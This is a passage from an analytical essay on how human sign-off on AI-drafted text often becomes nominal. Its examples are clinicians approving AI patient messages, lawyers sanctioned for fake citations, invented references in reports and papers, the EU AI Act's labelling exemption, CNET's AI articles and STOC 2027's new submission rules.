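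If a better model cut the error rate to 0.2%, there would be 20 dangerous drafts, and the same reviewers would let 14 of them reach patients. To match that with the original model, reviewers would have to catch 86% of the errors instead of 30%. Reviewers might also relax as the drafts improved. If they caught only 10%, patients would receive 18 dangerous messages, still far fewer than 70. In this example, improving the drafts protects patients more than any realistic improvement in reviewing them, although the signature on each message would then be a less reliable check.

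An individual clinician would notice very little of this. If 100 clinicians split the original 10,000 drafts equally, each would see 100 drafts, of which one on average would be dangerous.

Doctors also make mistakes in their own replies, so AI did not add all the harm in the 70 messages. The drafts make things worse if the same clinicians would have made a dangerous error in 0.5% of replies written from scratch, which would be 50 messages, but better if that rate were 1%, which would be 100. The cataract study suggests the comparison may favour AI for routine questions, but nobody has settled it for messages from patients who may be seriously ill.

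Audit logs cannot be used to measure how often doctors catch errors either, because they do not record which approved drafts were wrong. A hospital could estimate its own rate only by having someone recheck sent messages or by planting errors in drafts as a routine audit.

### What patients prefer to be told

Patients cannot easily do this checking themselves. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University's health system. Each respondent read up to three imaginary exchanges, about a prescription refill, a drug's side effect and a possible cancer on a scan. Either physicians or a language model had written the reply. Regardless of who had written the reply, the researchers labeled the author as human, as AI or not at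 all, so some labels were deliberately false.

Respondents rated the AI's replies 0.30 points higher than human replies on a five-point scale of satisfaction, and 0.43 points higher for how cared for they felt. But they were 0.13 points less satisfied when the label named AI than when it named a human, regardless of who had written the reply. Omitting the label made no significant difference compared with naming a human, probably because people assume that doctors write their own messages. All the effects were small, and 78% of respondents were satisfied even when the label named AI.

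The respondents were volunteers, mostly well educated, who judged invented messages. Physicians had checked the AI's replies for accuracy before the respondents saw them. The survey therefore shows that patients like the length and tone of AI replies, but not that they could recognise a dangerous one such as the ketoacidosis draft, which they might have rated as warm.

Cavalier and colleagues argue for telling patients when AI drafted a message, because patients have a right to know where information about their care comes from and disclosure lowers satisfaction only slightly. They also asked respondents to rank five possible notices. The favourite, which a third ranked first, was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools."

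## Invented references in signed court filings, reports and papers

Readers usually cannot tell from a finished text whether the person who signed it checked anything, but a reference to a work that does not exist is an exception. Language models sometimes invent references with plausible authors, titles and dates, and anyone who tries to open the source will find nothing there. If such a reference is still in the signed version, the signer did not read the source. The invented reference therefore tests the signer's checking by accident, much as a planted error does on purpose.

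This holds however the reference got into the text. On 4 December 2026, in *State v. Smith*, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a criminal appeal brief. According to Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026), the lawyer denied using generative AI to write that part and could not explain where the cases came from, but admitted she had not checked enough. The court did not need to decide whether AI was involved before it struck the citations and the arguments that relied on them, and referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel.

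### What a lawyer's signature certifies

US law defines a lawyer's signature more precisely than ICMJE defines an author's. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who files a paper in a civil case in a federal trial court certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that it has no improper purpose, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it, and that its factual claims have evidence or probably will.

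A lawyer who signs a brief certifies that they did some work before signing. They do not guarantee that the brief is right, and they can lose every argument without breaking the rule. ICMJE's fourth criterion, by contrast, is mainly a promise about what the author will do later.

An earlier version of the rule, quoted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Business Guides, Inc. v. Chromatic Communications Enterprises, Inc* (1991), stated that a signature certified "that the signer has read" the paper. The drafters dropped those words in 1993. In notes printed with *Rule 11. Signing Pleadings, Motions, and Other Papers*, they explained that the words were unnecessary because the other duties obviously require reading the paper.

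What counts as reasonable depends partly on how much time the lawyer had and whether they had to rely on a client or another lawyer for information. But the signer cannot hand the duty to a colleague. Richmond (2025), in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement*, quotes the Supreme Court's view that a signing lawyer represents that he "personally has applied his own judgment". Richmond adds that lawyers too often treat signing as a rote task.

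### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that he had sued too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wrote the response after researching it with ChatGPT. Schwartz could not practise in the federal court hearing the case, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it.

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Judge P. Kevin Castel describes how LoDuca reviewed the filing. LoDuca testified that he "was basically looking for a flow" and for large grammatical errors. He trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years, and did not read any of the cited cases or ask how Schwartz had found them.

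At least six of the cases did not exist. When Avianca's lawyers reported in a brief that they could not find them, LoDuca forwarded the brief to Schwartz without reading it. Castel then ordered LoDuca to supply copies. Schwartz compiled excerpts that ChatGPT had generated, and LoDuca swore to a statement enclosing them. One supposed judgment began as a claim over a man's death and turned into another man's complaint about missing a flight because of overbooking. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish" and thought that anyone who read the opening passages would have noticed.

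Castel treated a poor inquiry as possibly only unreasonable, but signing after no inquiry at all as bad faith. The distinction mattered because judges in that court must find bad faith before imposing Rule 11 sanctions that the other side did not request, although some other federal courts set a lower bar. He fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000 and made them write to Mata and to every judge whom the fake cases named as an author. He wrote that the record "would look quite different" if they had admitted the problem promptly.

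LoDuca checked about as little as Dr Hale did in the invented blood-pressure paper, but he had less excuse because court decisions are public. Schwartz testified that he knew of free websites where he could look up decisions. He had searched for the case about the dead man and not found it.

### More than 2,300 cases

In April 2025, Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It also includes a few decisions in which the AI use was only alleged. By late November 2026 the total was 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

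In June, *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reported 1,600 cases. The United States accounted for 1,116 of them, partly because its court records are easier to search. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reports that a separate British count, which includes suspected cases, reached 100 in October. Most of the people in Charlotin's database were representing themselves, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

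Courts treat people who represent themselves much more gently than they treat lawyers. Of the 50 most recent entries on Charlotin's list in early May 2026, 28 concerned people representing themselves and 18 concerned lawyers. Those representing themselves usually got a warning, and Charlotin listed no payment for any of them. He listed payments for nine of the lawyers, ranging from $1,000 to $17,200, with a median of $2,500. Several of the other cases were still open.

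The Alabama lawyer with the $17,200 bill also received a filing ban and a referral to the bar for possible discipline. ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* reports two larger penalties from early 2026, $109,700 in combined sanctions and costs against one Oregon lawyer and a $30,000 fine from a federal appeals court. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes another case, in which a federal judge barred a lawyer from continuing to represent his clients and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs.

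Invented cases have also reached the people who are supposed to catch them. The database lists both a prosecutor and a judge for one Georgia case. The state's Supreme Court suspended the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months and threw out the trial court's order. In Quebec, a court annulled an arbitrator's award that relied on nonexistent authorities.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

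In July 2025 Australia's employment department published a review it had commissioned from the consultancy Deloitte for about A$440,000. The review was about how far people can rely on a computer system that automatically penalises job seekers who don't meet their obligations.

Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic who studies health and welfare law, noticed a reference to a nonexistent book attributed to a colleague, Lisa Burton Crawford. He caught it because he happened to know her work; he had never heard of the book, and its title was outside her field. Rudge found other invented references and a made-up quotation from a judge, and alerted the press, as the Associated Press reported that October. Neither Deloitte's internal checks nor the department's had caught these errors.

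Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed its use of a language model, and refunded the last instalment of its fee, about A$98,000, which was less than a quarter of the total. The department said the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed. That may be true, but the department was paying for expert judgement based on evidence, and some of the evidence cited did not exist. Unlike in LoDuca's case, no individual had to answer for the references, because the contract was with the firm.

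### Counting invented references in research papers

Researchers have to decide for themselves which references in a research paper are fake, because no judge rules on them. A wrong year or a misspelt name may only mean that someone read the work but copied its details carelessly.

| Papers checked | Invented references found |
|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025, 4,841 accepted papers | 100, in 53 papers |
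| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP conferences, 2024 and 2025 | At least one in each of nearly 300 papers |
| SIGCSE TS 2025 | 3 |
| SIGCSE TS 2026 | 17, in seven publications |
| 50 survey papers on AI | 13, in four papers |

The figures for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, come from GPTZero, a company that sells AI detection. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) explains that GPTZero's software flagged references it could not verify in academic databases or on the web, and the company's staff then checked each one. About 1% of the papers had at least one fake reference. Three to five expert reviewers had assessed each of those papers without catching the problem, so peer review did not make up for the failure of the writers' own sign-off.

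The second row, on language-processing conferences, comes from *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026). Half of the affected papers appeared at EMNLP 2025, the latest conference in the study.

*Testing Our Foundations* (2026) covers several computing education conferences and journals. Its researchers checked 464 suspicious references by hand and counted only 30 as invented, usually because more than one detail was wrong. In one case, the supposed co-authors were all prominent in the field but had published nothing together that year. Such a strict method probably misses some invented references.

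Errors in automated counts can be harder to notice. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) re-audits the 50 survey papers in the last row. Nine of the 13 likely fabrications were in papers from which the audit's first version had extracted no references, so finding no fabrications in those papers would not have shown that their references were real.

The largest of these studies, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), covers four collections of papers and finds invented references in journals at every level of impact, with a disproportionate share coming from junior researchers. Moderators at the preprint server arXiv reject many of the affected manuscripts, apparently because of other faults, but most of the invented references still get through. Once published, they spread into bibliographic databases, where later searches may return records of works that don't exist.

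An invented reference does not make a paper's results wrong, which is one reason penalties vary. The machine learning conference ICLR warned authors in 2025 that it could reject papers over false content from a language model. In May 2026 arXiv announced one-year bans for authors who submit papers with clear evidence, such as invented references, that they did not check a model's output. *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) reports even plainer evidence in some submissions to ICLR 2027, such as notes to the authors to replace placeholder results with real ones.

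In *AI can assist research, but people must bear academic responsibility*, Li (2026) reports a case described by Sun Shujun, a Chinese journal editor. An author admitted using ChatGPT without checking its output and offered to delete the affected passages, but the journal rejected the paper. Sun held that all the named authors were responsible. Deleting the passages would have removed the evidence that a review was missing, but the review would still not have been done.

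### Why personal penalties have not stopped it

Lawyers already face the kind of personal liability that Stern and Lemmens wanted for guest authors. Yet US decisions on AI hallucinations involving a lawyer rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 10 October, according to the count of Charlotin's data in Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026). In June 2026, Masnick reported on the technology site Techdirt that lawyers for a campaign group, after being caught citing fake cases, had filed a corrected brief that contained more fake cases.

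These figures do not prove that penalties fail, because the database leaves out lawyers who fear a fine, check the draft and delete a fake case. Nobody knows how many filings involve AI, so the number with invented cases could be rising while their share of AI-assisted filings falls.

Low odds of punishment probably explain a good deal, although the odds of detection are not especially low once a fake is in a brief, since the opposing lawyer has every reason to look up the cases. It is more important that most unchecked briefs contain no fake. In money alone:

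expected penalty = chance of a fake × chance that the court learns of it × penalty

Suppose that 2% of unchecked briefs contain a fake reference, courts learn of half of them and the penalty is $2,500, the median in the May entries. Skipping the check then costs an average of $25 a brief, while two hours spent reading the cases might cost $600. A $109,700 penalty would raise the expected cost of skipping the check to about $1,100, but that would fall to $110 if a better model reduced the chance of a fake to 0.2%. The percentages and the hourly rate are invented, and many lawyers would worry more about a damaged reputation or the loss of a licence than about the fine. But as models improve, a penalty for fake references gives lawyers less reason to read the cases.

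Time pressure is a weaker explanation. It can explain why a lawyer does not read 30 long judgments, but checking that a case exists takes about a minute. In *Mata*, the court had given the lawyers an extra month.

Schwartz could plausibly blame ignorance in 2023, when he thought ChatGPT was "a super search engine". The programmer Simon Willison expected the publicity to deter other lawyers, but by 2025 he called that assumption naive (Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*). Ignorance still helps to explain mistakes by people without a lawyer. Among professionals, misplaced trust in specialised software may now matter more than ignorance. In the May entries, Charlotin names tools from the legal research company LexisNexis in two cases and the legal assistant CoCounsel in a third.

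Greater use of AI must account for part of the rise. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. AI may also be increasing the number of lawsuits, though this is hard to prove, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*.

Robert reports that cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Part of the fall may disappear as Charlotin finds more cases. His database held about 712 at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). If the quarterly figures cover the whole database, it now has 944 cases from before 2026, so he has added more than 200 older cases since then.

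Even if the decline is real, it is poor evidence that lawyers are reading more. Charlotin mostly attributes it to better AI models and tools. He also thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered.

Older evidence on Rule 11 is also lukewarm. In a survey of federal judges for the Federal Judicial Center's *Final Report on Rule 11 to the Advisory Committee on Civil Rules*, only about one in ten rated the rule very effective, and slightly more called it ineffective. Until the rule changed in 1993, after the survey, judges had to punish violations and the text mentioned reading the filing. The survey covered groundless filings in general, which are harder to identify than citations to cases that do not exist.

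Personal liability ensures that someone has to answer for a filing, and it can make that person pay the opponent's costs. It probably also persuades many lawyers to check that the cases they cite exist, but there is little sign that it makes them read those cases.

### Real references that nobody read

A real reference does not prove that the signer opened the source. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, which the Delaware Court of Chancery decided on 13 November 2026, a lawyer had cited genuine cases but attributed invented quotations to them. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, recounts that after the lawyer learned of the problem, he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the false account of the cases. The lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 himself and did not punish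 the firm. Brinsa points out that someone still had to open the decisions and compare them with the argument, which was harder than changing the punctuation.

Six of the 50 entries from May likewise involved only false quotations or misdescribed cases. Courts can detect these errors only if someone reads the source.

Software can now find most invented references before a text is filed or published. Charlotin has built a checker, and the non-profit Free Law Project offers free tools for comparing AI output with court records. These tools are worth using because fake cases waste the time of courts and opponents. But using them also removes the evidence that nobody read the sources.

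Suppose a model drafts a brief with 30 references, of which three are invented and four are real cases that do not support the argument. A lawyer would find both problems by reading all 30. But if the lawyer only runs a tool that checks whether each case exists, they will delete the three fakes in seconds and file the brief with the other four. With the fakes gone, the opposing lawyer would have to read those four decisions to discover the lack of review, rather than just search for a case and find nothing.

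## The European Union's labelling exemption for AI text reviewed by a human

Under Article 50(4) of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, a publisher does not have to tell readers that AI wrote a text if a person reviewed it before publication. The rule has applied since 2 August 2026. An American lawyer who signs a filing without checking it risks a fine. The European Union also fines publishers, but the exemption gives them an added incentive to check.

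The article covers AI-generated or AI-altered text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. Whoever uses the AI must tell readers that the text was generated or altered by AI, except in some police work. They are also exempt if the text has undergone "a process of human review or editorial control" and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

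ICMJE asks authors both to disclose their use of AI and to review its output carefully, while the AI Act lets publishers choose between the two. A sensible argument for the exemption is that readers lose little by not knowing a model drafted a text if an expert has checked it against its sources, and that the exemption gives publishers a reason to pay for the expert.

No authority inspects the review before publication, so a publisher can skip both the label and the review and still claim that a review took place. Unless somebody investigates, this is cheaper than adding the label or paying for a proper review. Editing companies already advertise the exemption. Proofed's *Your EU AI Content Needs Human Review* (2026) explains the labelling duty and then tells businesses, "There is a way around this, however." It adds that most teams' reviews fall short of what the law requires.

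### Which texts need a label

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) define the terms that Article 50(4) leaves open. A text counts as published if a fairly large and indefinite number of people can read it, even if they have to pay. Private professional correspondence does not count, so the rule does not cover AI-drafted messages from doctors to patients. It also does not cover documents on a company's internal network.

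"Matters of public interest" include politics, public services, the courts, health, the environment and consumer safety, along with any economic, scientific or cultural development that people might debate. The Commission's examples of covered text include a summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision, a lifestyle article comparing how diets affect a disease, and a listed company's report to investors. The rule does not cover fantasy novels, a consultant's advice to a client, or product descriptions that make no claims about things like health or safety.

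The duty falls on the organisation that decides to use the AI, not on the employee who types the prompt. It also applies to organisations outside the EU that expect people in the EU to read the result.

### What counts as human review

The guidelines define human review as "the deliberate examination of the substance of the content" by one or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. They give academic peer review as an example. The review must at least include checking the facts. Editorial control means that someone such as an editor-in-chief has and uses the authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, including whether the facts are right and the sources trustworthy.

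Several things do not qualify:

- correcting spelling or grammar
- having an editorial policy, without more
- review by software
- "cursory editorial approval without substantive engagement"

This is the clearest legal definition of nominal oversight in the rules discussed so far. It would cover the reviews by Dr Hale, who changed one adjective, and Peter LoDuca, who read for "flow".

The definition covers most of what a reviewer needs, but it puts knowledge under human review and the power to change or reject the text under editorial control. The law requires only human review "or" editorial control, so a knowledgeable reviewer whose objections the publisher can ignore might still satisfy the first half of the test. Whoever holds editorial responsibility can presumably stop publication, but need not have read the text. Fact-checking implies access to the evidence. The guidelines do not mention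 how much time a reviewer should have.

They also don't require the reviewer to be independent. A listed company can publish an AI-generated sustainability report without a label if its own professionals, such as compliance staff, have reviewed it. A drug company could do the same with an article about the benefits of its product, and the rule wouldn't require it to disclose that it sponsored the article.

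The Commission gives examples on both sides of the line:

| Text | What happened before publication | Label needed? |
|---|---|---|
| AI summary of a newspaper article | The editor-in-chief controlled the content, and the publisher holds responsibility | No |
| AI-altered academic blog post | Colleagues peer-reviewed it, and the research centre holds responsibility | No |
| AI-generated public safety warning | A public official approved it for the responsible agency | No |
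| AI-supported translation of a human-written article | A person reviewed the translation | No |
| AI-generated articles on EU policy | Nobody deliberately reviewed them | Yes |
| AI-generated articles | A second AI system reviewed and edited them, and a human editor checked the grammar | Yes |
| Self-published AI-generated book on climate change | No competent person reviewed it | Yes |

The examples are easier to classify than most real cases. An article that colleagues have peer-reviewed clearly differs from one that nobody opened, but it is unclear whether the exemption would cover a text whose editor read it quickly, knew the subject fairly well and checked two of fifteen claims. Even the safety warning example is ambiguous, because the official "approved" the warning but the example does not specify what the official examined, and approval alone is insufficient elsewhere in the guidelines.

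An editor's approval covers only the version the editor saw. If AI substantively changes the text after that, the exemption no longer applies, and the publisher must add a label or have someone review the new version. Many websites could let software shorten or translate approved articles automatically, and each new version would need its own review or a label.

Under the guidelines, publishers should also disclose who holds editorial responsibility. The responsible party can be a person, a job function or the whole publishing company, and its identity and contact details should be easy to find, for example in a website's terms and conditions. Yet the same guidelines rule out terms of use as a place for the AI label, because people often do not read them. Readers may therefore be able to find out who is legally responsible for an article but not who checked it, and no individual editor has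 to confirm by name that a review took place.

### The legal force of the guidelines

Unlike Article 50(4) itself, the Commission's guidelines are not legally binding. They state that only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the act. A court could decide that "human review" requires more or less than the Commission thinks.

On 20 July 2026 the Commission approved only the content of the draft guidelines, because the law was about to take effect and translation would take time. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) explains that the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption, once all the language versions were ready. They appear to have been adopted by early November. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), a web page last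 updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted and offers them in 23 languages. Publishers therefore had to obey the law for some time before the guidelines formally applied.

### What the Code of Practice asks publishers to document

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out how an organisation can show that it complies. Independent experts drafted the code, which came out on 10 June. Signing it is voluntary (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026).

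When a text needs a label, the Code requires the letters "AI" in capitals, placed where readers will notice them without clicking, such as near the headline. The Commission provides free icons, including ones that read "AI generated" and "AI modified". The Code cautions that the label shows where a text came from, not whether readers can trust it.

Under the Code, signatories should have a policy on human review or editorial control before publication for texts that use the exemption. The policy must give the name, role and contact details of the person or organisation with editorial responsibility, and an overview of the procedures and staff assigned to review. Signatories must also publish contact details for whoever is responsible.

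Under the final Code, signatories do not have to document individual reviews, though they "may" record more about the review. JD Supra's *EU AI Act* reports that the first draft would have required organisations relying on the exemption to keep logs identifying the human reviewer and the date of approval.

According to the guidelines, having an editorial policy is not enough to earn the exemption, because someone has to examine the text. But the Code mainly asks signatories to be able to produce a policy. A signatory could therefore follow the Code faithfully and still have no record to show an authority that asks who checked a particular article. The Code acknowledges that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the law.

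There are reasons for the lighter version, but the drafters probably gave up too much. A logged name gives an authority someone to question about the article, and people may read more carefully when they expect questions. On the other side, logging every text would burden a small publisher, and the Code is careful to protect editorial independence and journalists' confidential sources. A log can also be worth little, since a name and a date don't prove that anyone read the text.

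Some publishers will have records anyway. Labrador CMS, a publishing system, advertises that it logs when a journalist edits AI-drafted text, as an "audit trail that backs up your editorial exemption". But as with doctors' edits to AI-drafted messages, such a log does not show whether anyone checked the substance, and a careful editor who finds nothing wrong would leave no edits.

Media companies can rely on their existing review procedures if they count as media service providers under the European Media Freedom Act and already follow editorial standards under media law or self-regulation. The Code requires a new policy only from everyone else, such as a bank or a charity that publishes AI-drafted reports. Relying on existing procedures is reasonable for a newspaper with fact-checkers, an editor and a press council to answer to, but it assumes that procedures designed for articles by reporters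 also work for articles by models. An editor who has worked with a reporter for years knows roughly what to check and can ask where a claim came from, but has neither advantage with a model's draft.

The law firm Taylor Wessing's *The DSA, the EMFA and the AI content conundrum* notes that when a media company formally declares under the Media Freedom Act that it exercises human review or editorial control over its AI content, it is in effect also claiming the labelling exemption. One general declaration may therefore cover thousands of articles.

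By the end of July about 190 organisations had signed the Code, roughly half of them small or recently founded companies. *Strong backing for the Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2026) currently lists 192 signatories for the part on labelling, including Lufthansa, Bulgari, the National Bank of Romania and a few news sites, such as 15min and Lrytas in Lithuania. News publishers have less to gain from signing than others because the guidelines let them use their existing procedures whether or not they sign.

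For other organisations, signing makes inspections easier. Authorities will concentrate on whether a signatory has kept its commitments, and may reduce a fine if it has. An organisation that has not signed must show by other means how it complies, and can expect more requests for information.

### Fines and enforcement

A company that breaches Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A media group with a turnover of €1 billion could face a fine of up to €30 million, while a small publisher with a turnover of €2 million could face up to €60,000. EU institutions can be fined up to €750,000.

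National authorities do most of the enforcement. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions, and the European Commission's AI Office has a limited role. The Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers, lists these powers but reports no investigations or fines. By early December 2026 the duty had applied for only four months, so it is too soon to judge how strictly authorities will enforce it.

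Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to an authority. This right helps less with this exemption than with most rules, because the absence of a label gives readers no particular reason to suspect a breach. Complaints are more likely to come from employees, competitors, or readers who find an obvious error.

An authority that investigates can check whether editors had time to read what they approved, even though it cannot observe whether they were paying attention. The Code requires an overview of the staff assigned to review, and the number of published articles is easy to count. If a website publishes 400 AI-drafted articles a day and one editor approves them all in an eight-hour shift, each article gets an average of 72 seconds. Reading 800 words takes about three minutes, without any checking, so the authority could reject the claim of review. It would be much harder to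 detect an editor who had 20 articles a day and skimmed them, and the authority might need a direct test such as planted errors.

### CNET's fact-checked articles

The American technology site CNET had made a similar claim of human review several years earlier. In November 2022 it began publishing personal finance explainers written by an AI system. CBS News' *CNET's decision to write stories with AI backfires* reports that CNET published 77 of them, about 1% of its output in that period, and called the project a test. *The Batch*, a newsletter on AI, reported in *CNET pauses its practice of writing news articles with AI* that editors either published the system's output whole or worked parts of it into their own text. Insiders said the purpose was to attract visitors from search engines and earn money from links to financial products.

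CNET published the articles under the byline "CNET Money Staff". It said on a linked page that automation technology had generated the article and that an editor had "thoroughly edited and fact-checked" it. In January 2023, after the news site Futurism drew attention to the articles, editor-in-chief Connie Guglielmo repeated that an editor had "reviewed, fact-checked and edited" all of them, according to Windows Central's *CNET proves the point*.

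After someone pointed out a factual error, CNET audited the whole set and corrected 41 of the 77 articles, or 53%. Guglielmo said a "small number" needed substantial correction, while others had minor faults such as incomplete company names or vague language (Engadget, *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles*). Some articles also contained phrases that were not original. The corrected articles included "What Is Compound Interest?" (Roush, 2023, *CNET found errors in more than half of its AI stories*). CNET paused its use of the tool.

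Article 50(4) does not apply to text published before August 2026, but CNET's articles are a useful test of it. They might not be in scope, because a basic explainer on savings accounts may not concern a matter of public debate, although the Commission's diet example suggests a broad reading. If they were in scope, CNET would meet the second condition, because the company and its editor-in-chief clearly held editorial responsibility.

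The first condition is harder to apply. On paper CNET met it, since it had human editors with the authority to change the text and a stated practice of fact-checking. Some of the errors suggest that the practice was weak. The Desk reports that one correction changed "APR" to "APY", a difference that a reviewer with "relevant knowledge" of personal finance should know. APY, the annual percentage yield, includes interest earned on interest, which APR, the annual percentage rate, leaves out. A savings account that pays 5% a year, with interest added monthly, has an APR of 5% and an APY of about 5.12%.

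But errors do not prove that nobody reviewed an article. The guidelines require an examination but do not require that it catch the errors, and the physicians in Biro and colleagues' study missed two thirds of the faulty drafts they reviewed. Many of CNET's corrections were also small, and there is no matching audit of its human-written articles for comparison. Some of the AI-written articles with substantial errors would probably have failed the test. For the rest, an authority would have had little evidence except CNET's description of its own procedures, which was the claim in doubt.

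### What readers lose with the label

Before the controversy, readers had to hover over the byline to see CNET's notice. If the EU's rules had required a label, this would not have been enough, because readers must be able to notice a label without doing anything. But if an authority had accepted CNET's claim that humans had reviewed the articles, the 2026 rule would have required no notice at all, which is less than CNET gave readers voluntarily in 2022.

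Futurism first reported CNET's quiet use of AI, and the errors were discovered afterwards. The news that one system had written all 77 finance explainers gave people a reason to look for more errors, whereas ordinary mistakes might never have prompted an audit of the whole set. A label can therefore help get a text corrected even if it doesn't indicate whether the text is accurate. The exemption removes this outside check from texts the publisher vouches for, although outsiders are the most likely to notice if the publisher is wrong.

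Readers also cannot tell why an article has no label. A person may have written it, an expert may have checked an AI draft, the subject may not be of public interest, or the publisher may have broken the law. Readers who have heard of the labelling rule may put too much trust in unlabelled articles.

Labelling all AI text would also have drawbacks. If a newspaper had to put the same icon on a carefully checked article and on one that nobody had read, the icon would not help readers choose between them, and the newspaper would have less reason to pay for the checking. Publishers could avoid both problems by stating that AI drafted an article and that a named editor checked it against its sources. Article 50(4) allows such a statement but does not require it.

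### A thousand versions of one story

The exemption works best for a single finished text that an editor can read from beginning to end, but newsrooms are starting to use AI to produce several versions of one report. For *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom*, Yu, Chi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 media professionals in Germany, China and Malaysia. The versions can vary in length, language and style for different audiences, and may also differ in their claims, context or caveats. The researchers argue that human approval is not sufficient evidence of editorial control, and cite the EU's exemption as an example of a rule that relies on such approval.

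A newsroom that publishes 50 stories a day in 20 versions each has 1,000 texts to review daily. At five minutes a text, that takes 83 hours, a full day's work for more than ten editors. Few newsrooms will hire ten editors to read near-identical articles, and an editor reading the fifteenth version of a story is unlikely to notice a missing caveat.

Under the guidelines, if AI makes a "substantive" change to an approved story and nobody reviews the result, the exemption no longer applies and the new version must be labelled. It can be hard to tell which changes are substantive. Yu and colleagues found that journalists were more willing to let AI change a story's form than its meaning, but that the boundary was hard to maintain in practice. Cutting a health story from 600 words to 80 may look like a change of form, but it changes the meaning if it removes the fact that the researchers tested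 the treatment only on mice. Only someone who compares the two versions will notice the omission.

AI can also affect a story before there is a draft to review. Journalists use chatbots, often set up to suit their own habits, to find sources and background. These tools help determine which people and viewpoints a journalist comes across, and the finished article doesn't show which were left out. An editor could confirm that every sentence is correct, and satisfy the guidelines, without noticing the omissions. The academics who signed DesignWrite's reviews had the same problem with studies the draft did not mention. Many of the people Yu and colleagues interviewed regarded the limits of their own tools as technical faults that better prompts or models would fix, so they may not have thought to look for missing people or viewpoints.

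News that AI writes for a single reader might fall outside the rule altogether. The guidelines give the example of a news summary that a chatbot generates for one user and nobody else can see. This summary is not a published text under Article 50(4), so it needs neither a label under that rule nor a reviewer, although other parts of the AI Act require chatbots to make clear that they are AI. It is less clear whether the rule applies when a newspaper's website generates a different version of an article for each subscriber. If each version counts as a private text, a newspaper could show AI-written articles to 100,000 subscribers without labelling or reviewing them, as long as each subscriber got a different version.

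## STOC 2027: asking authors to show that they understand their papers

Under the EU's labelling exemption, readers have to trust a publisher's claim that someone reviewed a text. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now asks authors for evidence that they understand their papers, most of which consist of mathematical proofs. Every paper submitted for its June 2027 meeting in Atlanta needs a video in which an author explains the work.

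### Correct papers that their authors cannot explain

In *Explaining the New Policies*, STOC's programme committee, which chooses the papers, describes a problem that checking for fake references would not find. People can now use AI to solve or make progress on an important open problem without understanding it, its area or why anyone studies it. The resulting paper may be correct, but its authors probably could not explain it well or answer questions about it.

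The committee expected this to cause three problems. It might receive too many papers to discuss properly. More of the papers would be mediocre, because newcomers don't know the conference's standards and so submit weak work. And people would travel to the conference to hear speakers who could not answer basic questions about their own results.

STOC had about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. Submissions to ITCS, another theory conference, rose by 66% for 2027, and those to the machine learning conference ICLR tripled from 20,000 to 60,000. The STOC committee expected 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more without new rules. Even with the new rules, STOC listed 1,665 papers in November 2026, about twice the usual number. If three of the committee's 99 members read each paper, the average member would have about 50 to read, compared with 24 in earlier years, though outside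 reviewers do some of the reviewing.

### The five rules

The committee adopted its rules by a vote after what it calls intense debates, and describes them as experiments.

| Rule | What the committee hopes to gain |
|---|---|
| At most five submissions per author | Few enough papers for proper discussion |
| Authors give their names | People stand behind their work, and it is easier to find reviewers without conflicts of interest |
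| Submissions are public | Authors send finished papers, and reviewers can use AI on them without breaching confidentiality |
| An author explains the paper on video | Authors understand the result and can present it |
| Authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose it | Help with research, writing and checking |

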